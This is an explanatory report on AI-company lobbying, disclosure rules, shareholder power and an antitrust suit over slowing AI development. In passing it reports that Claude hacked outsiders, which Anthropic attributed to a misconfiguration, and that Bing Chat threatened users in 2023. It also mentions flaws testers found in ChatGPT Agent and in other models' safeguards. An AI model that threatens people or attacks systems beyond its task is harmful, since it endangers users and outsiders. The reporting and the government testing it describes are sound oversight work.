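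Comments to federal agencies reveal much more than lobbying reports because they usually contain the whole argument. Anyone could read and criticise OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan, including its request for relief from state laws, months before the plan came out. OpenAI's lobbying report at the end of that year was harder to find and contained almost nothing about what the company wanted.

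Companies write public comments knowing that critics will read them, and can save their less popular requests for meetings. Congress doesn't run comment dockets for its bills, so the FRONTIER Act has no public file of comments.

### The European Union

Lobbyists in Brussels sign up to the EU's Transparency Register, where they list the laws they are trying to influence and give their yearly lobbying costs as a broad range. Registration is technically voluntary, but senior officials of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, may not meet unregistered lobbyists and must publish the lobbying meetings they hold.

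Outsiders can therefore see who met whom, which they cannot learn from the American federal reports. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, used these records to count 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with companies or trade associations. The count gives a good idea of who had access while the AI Act was being negotiated, but not of what was said in the meetings.

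People can use the EU's law on access to documents to find out what companies told officials. It covers the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Time magazine got OpenAI's 2022 paper on the AI Act by requesting it from the Commission. The paper set out the company's case against the high-risk classification in its own words, which a list of lobbying subjects would not have done.

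OpenAI sent the paper in September 2022, but it became public only when Time published its story on 20 June 2023, six days after the Parliament had adopted its version of the law. Officials can also withhold documents to protect commercial secrets or a decision they have not yet made, so the most useful documents may be the hardest to get in time.

The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress. If Anthropic had sent its draft to the Commerce Department, a journalist could have requested it under the Act. Because the company gave it to congressional offices, the public depended on a leak to see it.

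### What each rule leaves out

| Form of influence | Rule that covers it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Paid lobbyists contacting Congress or senior officials | Quarterly federal reports | The side taken, the officials' names and the spending on each subject |
| A chief executive's occasional visits | A registered company adds the cost to its total | That the visits took place |
| Technical talks with career civil servants | Usually only freedom of information requests | Most of what people said |
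| Lobbying through a trade association | The association's own reports | Which member decided the group's position |
| Advertisements urging people to contact Congress | Only the tax-code accounting methods count them | The cost, if a company uses the lobbying law's method |
| Gifts to super PACs | Election filings | The original donor, if a nonprofit passed the money on |
| Gifts to 501(c)(4) organisations | Annual tax returns | The donors' names |
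| State lobbying | State reports and, in California, bill analyses | The changes a company asked for |
| Comments to federal agencies | Public dockets | Requests made in private |
| Lobbying of EU institutions | The register, published meetings and document requests | Exact spending and unrecorded conversations |
| Draft bills given to Congress | No rule requires publication | The text, until somebody leaks or publishes it |

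## What besides disclosure can hold the companies to account?

Journalists and departing employees have the clearest record of changing what frontier developers do. Government testers have also got developers to fix faults in their products. Other mechanisms have achieved less. Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders, a lawsuit over the proposed AI slowdown has produced no reported ruling, and a public record of who helped write a bill is still only a proposal in the United States.

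### Reporters and former employees

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The report prompted Altman to apologise within days, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. The change mattered politically because former employees are among the few people who can tell legislators whether a company's account of its own safety work is true.

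Press scrutiny of Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action had a smaller effect. After Transformer revealed that the group could not use the first gift to influence federal elections, Anthropic itself disclosed the restriction when it announced the second gift. Politico's publication of the company's draft bill in October 2026 led to a promise to revise it.

Resignations can also put pressure on a company. Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace three days after Jacob Coxon resigned, and publicly affirmed Coxon's concerns. But the essay may have had little to do with the resignation, since Amodei could have been planning it for weeks. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) suggests that he had another reason to affirm the concerns, which was that Anthropic could hardly deny dangers it had to describe in the prospectus it was preparing.

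Outsiders can't rely on leaks and resignations, because these depend on someone's willingness to take a risk. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. It would probably not protect an employee who revealed that her company was privately lobbying against a bill it praised in public.

Reporters also depend heavily on the industry for information. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of AI coverage in the New York Times in which 67% of quotations came from technology company representatives and 6% from civil society.

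### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from nonprofits that had criticised it, at least seven of them according to NBC News. Musk was suing to stop the company's conversion into a more conventional business, and OpenAI suspected that he was behind some of its other opponents.

In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin of Encode at his home. Encode had three full-time employees and had campaigned for the bill. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, said the company had asked for his group's communications with journalists, congressional offices and others about OpenAI's restructuring.

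Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, and Kwon said this raised fair questions about who was funding the group and whether it was working with Musk. Calvin and Johnston said their groups had received no money from Musk. Calvin objected that OpenAI was using the case to intimidate supporters of SB 53. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great".

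OpenAI had a reasonable argument for asking Encode about its funding, but a much weaker one for seeking messages about a state bill, which had little to do with whether the company could restructure. Whatever OpenAI intended, a group with three employees has to find a lawyer and spend time answering such a demand, which may discourage other small nonprofits from voicing criticism.

### What the companies choose to publish

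Companies can make their lobbying easier to check by publishing their policy positions and the text they send to officials. The table compares what three developers have published with what outsiders learned in other ways.

| Company | What it has published | What came out another way |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A federal blueprint, a list of state laws it supports and a statement on political donations | Its 2022 paper to European officials, which Time obtained through a document request |
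| Anthropic | A detailed federal framework, statements on particular bills and its gifts to Public First Action | Its draft bill, which Politico obtained, and the limit on its first gift, which Transformer revealed |
| Google | Comments to US agencies, general promises on standards and a list of trade associations it belongs to | Its disagreement with Anthropic over the Massachusetts bill, which The Information reported |

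Anthropic's proposals are the most specific, which makes it easier to catch the company contradicting itself. Critics attacked the October draft so quickly because they could compare it with the June framework line by line. Google is harder to hold to a position. Hassabis published his plan for a standards body on his personal page, so Google could reject the plan without breaking any promise.

When publication is voluntary, a company can publish a principle and keep private the amendment that undermines it. Openness can also put a company at a disadvantage. In a passage of its prospectus quoted by Lansing, Anthropic complains that regulators have used its disclosures as a basis for scrutinising it more closely than "less transparent competitors". If that happens often, companies will publish less. A rule requiring every developer to publish the draft bills it gives to legislators would remove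 this disadvantage, but Congress has not adopted one.

### Trackers and grades

Tracking websites make election filings easier for voters to use. Common Dreams describes one called AI Money Watch, which the progressive group Demand Progress launched during the 2026 primaries. It uses federal filings to show where the super PAC Leading the Future has spent money. At its launch, it covered 21 races and 13 endorsed candidates. It showed that the super PAC's three largest beneficiaries were all Democrats, although several of its main backers were major donors to Trump's movement.

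The site covers only one side of the contest. At launch, it showed that Leading the Future had spent $5.7 million against Alex Bores, but not what Public First was spending to support him. Some other trackers cover both networks. All the trackers miss whatever the filings leave out, and there is little evidence so far that any of them has changed how a donor or candidate behaves.

Graded comparisons try to judge companies' conduct as well as their spending. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In its December 2025 edition, outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. The index considers how companies engage with safety legislation, but only as one of about three dozen indicators, so a developer could lobby against every safety bill and still get a decent grade for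 its testing. The institute also lobbies on the same questions, and its president signed November's statement against Anthropic, so a company with a bad grade can easily call it biased.

The Center for Political Accountability scores large public companies on how well they disclose and oversee their election spending. Its index is more useful for comparing political conduct, but it leaves out lobbying and private companies.

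### Recording who helped to write a law

A legislative footprint is a public record of the outsiders who contributed to a bill. Since 2024, German ministries have had to state in the notes to a draft law how much lobbyists contributed to its content. Registered lobbyists must also upload the main position papers they send to the government or parliament.

The United States does not require legislators to disclose a company's role in drafting a bill. In 2013 the New York Times found from emails that Citigroup's recommendations were reflected in more than 70 lines of an 85-line House bill on financial derivatives. Nothing in the bill disclosed this. If a member of Congress had introduced Anthropic's draft word for word, she would not have had to name the company either.

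A rule like Germany's would probably have made Anthropic publish its draft. It would help less with influence that leaves no text. Officials must decide which contributions were large enough to mention, and a developer can still persuade a minister in conversation to drop a clause.

### Cooling-off periods and conflicts of interest

Cooling-off periods limit how soon former officials can lobby their old colleagues. Former senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former House members must wait one. House aides who earned at least three-quarters of a member's salary may not lobby their former office for one year after leaving.

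These limits are narrow. Justin Maturo left a House member's office in January 2026 and was a registered Anthropic lobbyist within three months. If he earned enough for the rule to apply, he could not approach his former office until January 2027, but he could contact the other 434 House members' offices immediately. Former officials may also advise a company behind the scenes from their first day out of government. Birhane and colleagues give a European example, Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became a shareholder in the French AI developer Mistral and an adviser to it.

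Longer bans would make these moves less valuable to companies, but they would also make it harder for governments to recruit people who understand AI, since many of them expect to return to industry.

Conflict-of-interest rules cover people who are still in office. US law forbids federal employees, including part-time advisers, to work on matters that would affect their own finances, unless the government grants a waiver. The White House gave David Sacks waivers in 2025 to work on AI and cryptocurrency. He had sold many of his holdings first, so the rules evidently had some effect. But in November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still had 449 investments with ties to AI. Sacks disputed the article and said he had followed the rules. Even if he was right, the administration that wants an adviser's help also decides whether to grant him a waiver.

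Academic advisers can have conflicts of interest too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined an article in which 17 researchers called for strong evidence before governments adopted far-reaching AI rules. Five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded technology companies. The researchers later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the affiliations. Their argument might still be right, but a legislator would want to know that some of them could lose money from regulation.

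### Government staff who can test the companies' claims

Officials can rely less on a developer's word if they employ people who can test its models. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute has also found ways around the safeguards of leading models and reported them to the developers.

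These successes were technical, and staff with the same skills could also check what companies tell legislators, such as Anthropic's claim that a misconfiguration best explained why Claude had hacked outsiders. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, now does some similar work.

Without such staff, officials may never see the relevant evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. The researchers think early AI regulation should aim to bring out such evidence, so that a lack of evidence doesn't become a reason to do nothing.

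Government testers also have weaknesses. They have mostly depended on developers' voluntary cooperation, so they have reason not to annoy the companies they examine. Companies also recruit from the testing bodies. Elizabeth Kelly, for example, ran the American testing centre's predecessor before she joined Anthropic.

### What investors can do

A company that sells shares to the public must describe the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if the description is materially misleading. Anthropic's prospectus therefore describes the company's politics more frankly than most corporate statements do. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned of investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. Anthropic still expects to keep supporting political groups and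 speaking out on AI policy.

Anthropic also told investors that it would probably keep asking for rules that could slow its growth "relative to competitors". A company that expected regulation to hurt its rivals more than itself would have less reason to write that. But lawyers draft risk factors to protect a company from lawsuits, so they include almost anything that could go wrong. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz says he thinks the company plays down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety. He also reads the prospectus as saying that, apart from hosting outside evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

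The passage on politics names no recipients and gives no sums. It doesn't have to, because no federal securities rule requires companies to report their political spending. Since 2015 Congress has repeatedly used spending bills to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from finalising such a rule.

Shareholders can ask for the information themselves. An investor can submit a proposal of up to 500 words after holding $25,000 of shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three, under thresholds the SEC adopted in 2020. The company can leave the proposal off the ballot on certain grounds, for example because it concerns ordinary business. Otherwise shareholders vote on it at the annual meeting, but the result usually doesn't bind the board.

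Advisory shareholder proposals can still work. Freed's center and its allies have used them to get more than a hundred companies to disclose political spending, often withdrawing a proposal once the company agreed. Companies that do not need their shareholders' approval have less reason to make a deal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes that Meta resisted activists' proposals on child safety for years. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the same subject.

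Anthropic's shareholders will also have trouble holding the company to account. Someone who bought shares when trading began in November 2026 must wait until at least November 2027 to submit a proposal. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and each founder has one vote on how to cast those votes. Four founders could therefore defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supported.

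Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, can elect and remove a majority of the company's board, and its trustees are supposed to consider more than profit. The trust could in principle ask whether the company's lobbying matches its mission. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company anyway, because they can overrule the trust if the employees agree.

Giving ordinary investors more power would not necessarily help. They could use it to demand an honest account of Anthropic's lobbying, but they could also use it to stop the company from asking for rules that reduce its profits.

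### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's company in a federal court in California. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Lawfare explains that courts automatically condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, and weigh the benefits of most others against the harm to competition. An agreement to pause AI development is a hard case because it restricts what competitors produce but may also prevent accidents.

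The plaintiffs argue that the companies reached their agreement mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described the pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but say competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

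The plaintiffs have some support from older cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The plaintiffs' problem is showing that there was an agreement at all. Four executives can praise the same idea without promising one another anything, and Musk doubted at the time that research would slow. But according to Lawfare, Anthropic had said earlier in the year that it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This conditional public offer is better evidence for the plaintiffs than a general call for caution.

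The court does not appear to have ruled on the case by early December 2026.

### Why companies may lobby together

The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for rules or for an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They would probably lose if they did, because of the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

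In the 1950s a group of railways paid for a publicity campaign against their competitors, the long-distance truckers. The railways helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks, and some of their material appeared under the names of apparently independent groups. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not forbid this, even though the railways wanted to hurt the truckers. In 1965 the Court applied the same principle to lobbying of executive officials. The Court makes an exception for shams, such as baseless lawsuits that a company files only to burden a competitor.

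The doctrine protects a basic political right, but it also makes antitrust law almost useless against regulatory capture. If Anthropic and OpenAI jointly asked Congress for a licence that would ruin every smaller developer, their request would be legal.

Two later cases show where the protection ends:

- In 1988 the Supreme Court refused it to makers of steel electrical conduit. They had packed a meeting of a private safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code, which many governments adopted as law.
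- In 1990 the Court refused it to lawyers in Washington who had jointly stopped taking poor defendants' cases until the city paid them more.

AI companies could be liable if they used shared private standards to shut out a competitor, or if they agreed to stop releasing models until Congress passed a law.

### The request for an antitrust waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". That is much narrower than the broad exemption Law360 describes, because a waiver for conversations would not clearly let the companies act on what they discussed. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting safety work.

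Antitrust officials have been sceptical that AI companies need an exemption to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, thinks legitimate cooperation on safety is already legal. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited any laboratory with a specific concern to discuss it. Most of the experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed clearer guidance. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks that doesn't require one.

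The companies' concern has some basis. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage useful cooperation, such as joint testing and shared information about dangers. In 2014, regulators issued a statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and a similar statement could cover technical warnings about AI models.

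Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing laws on joint research would only partly protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust claims. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, but its answer does not bind private plaintiffs. Even if the department did not object, the companies could face another suit like September's. Only Congress could rule out such a suit, by writing an exemption into law.
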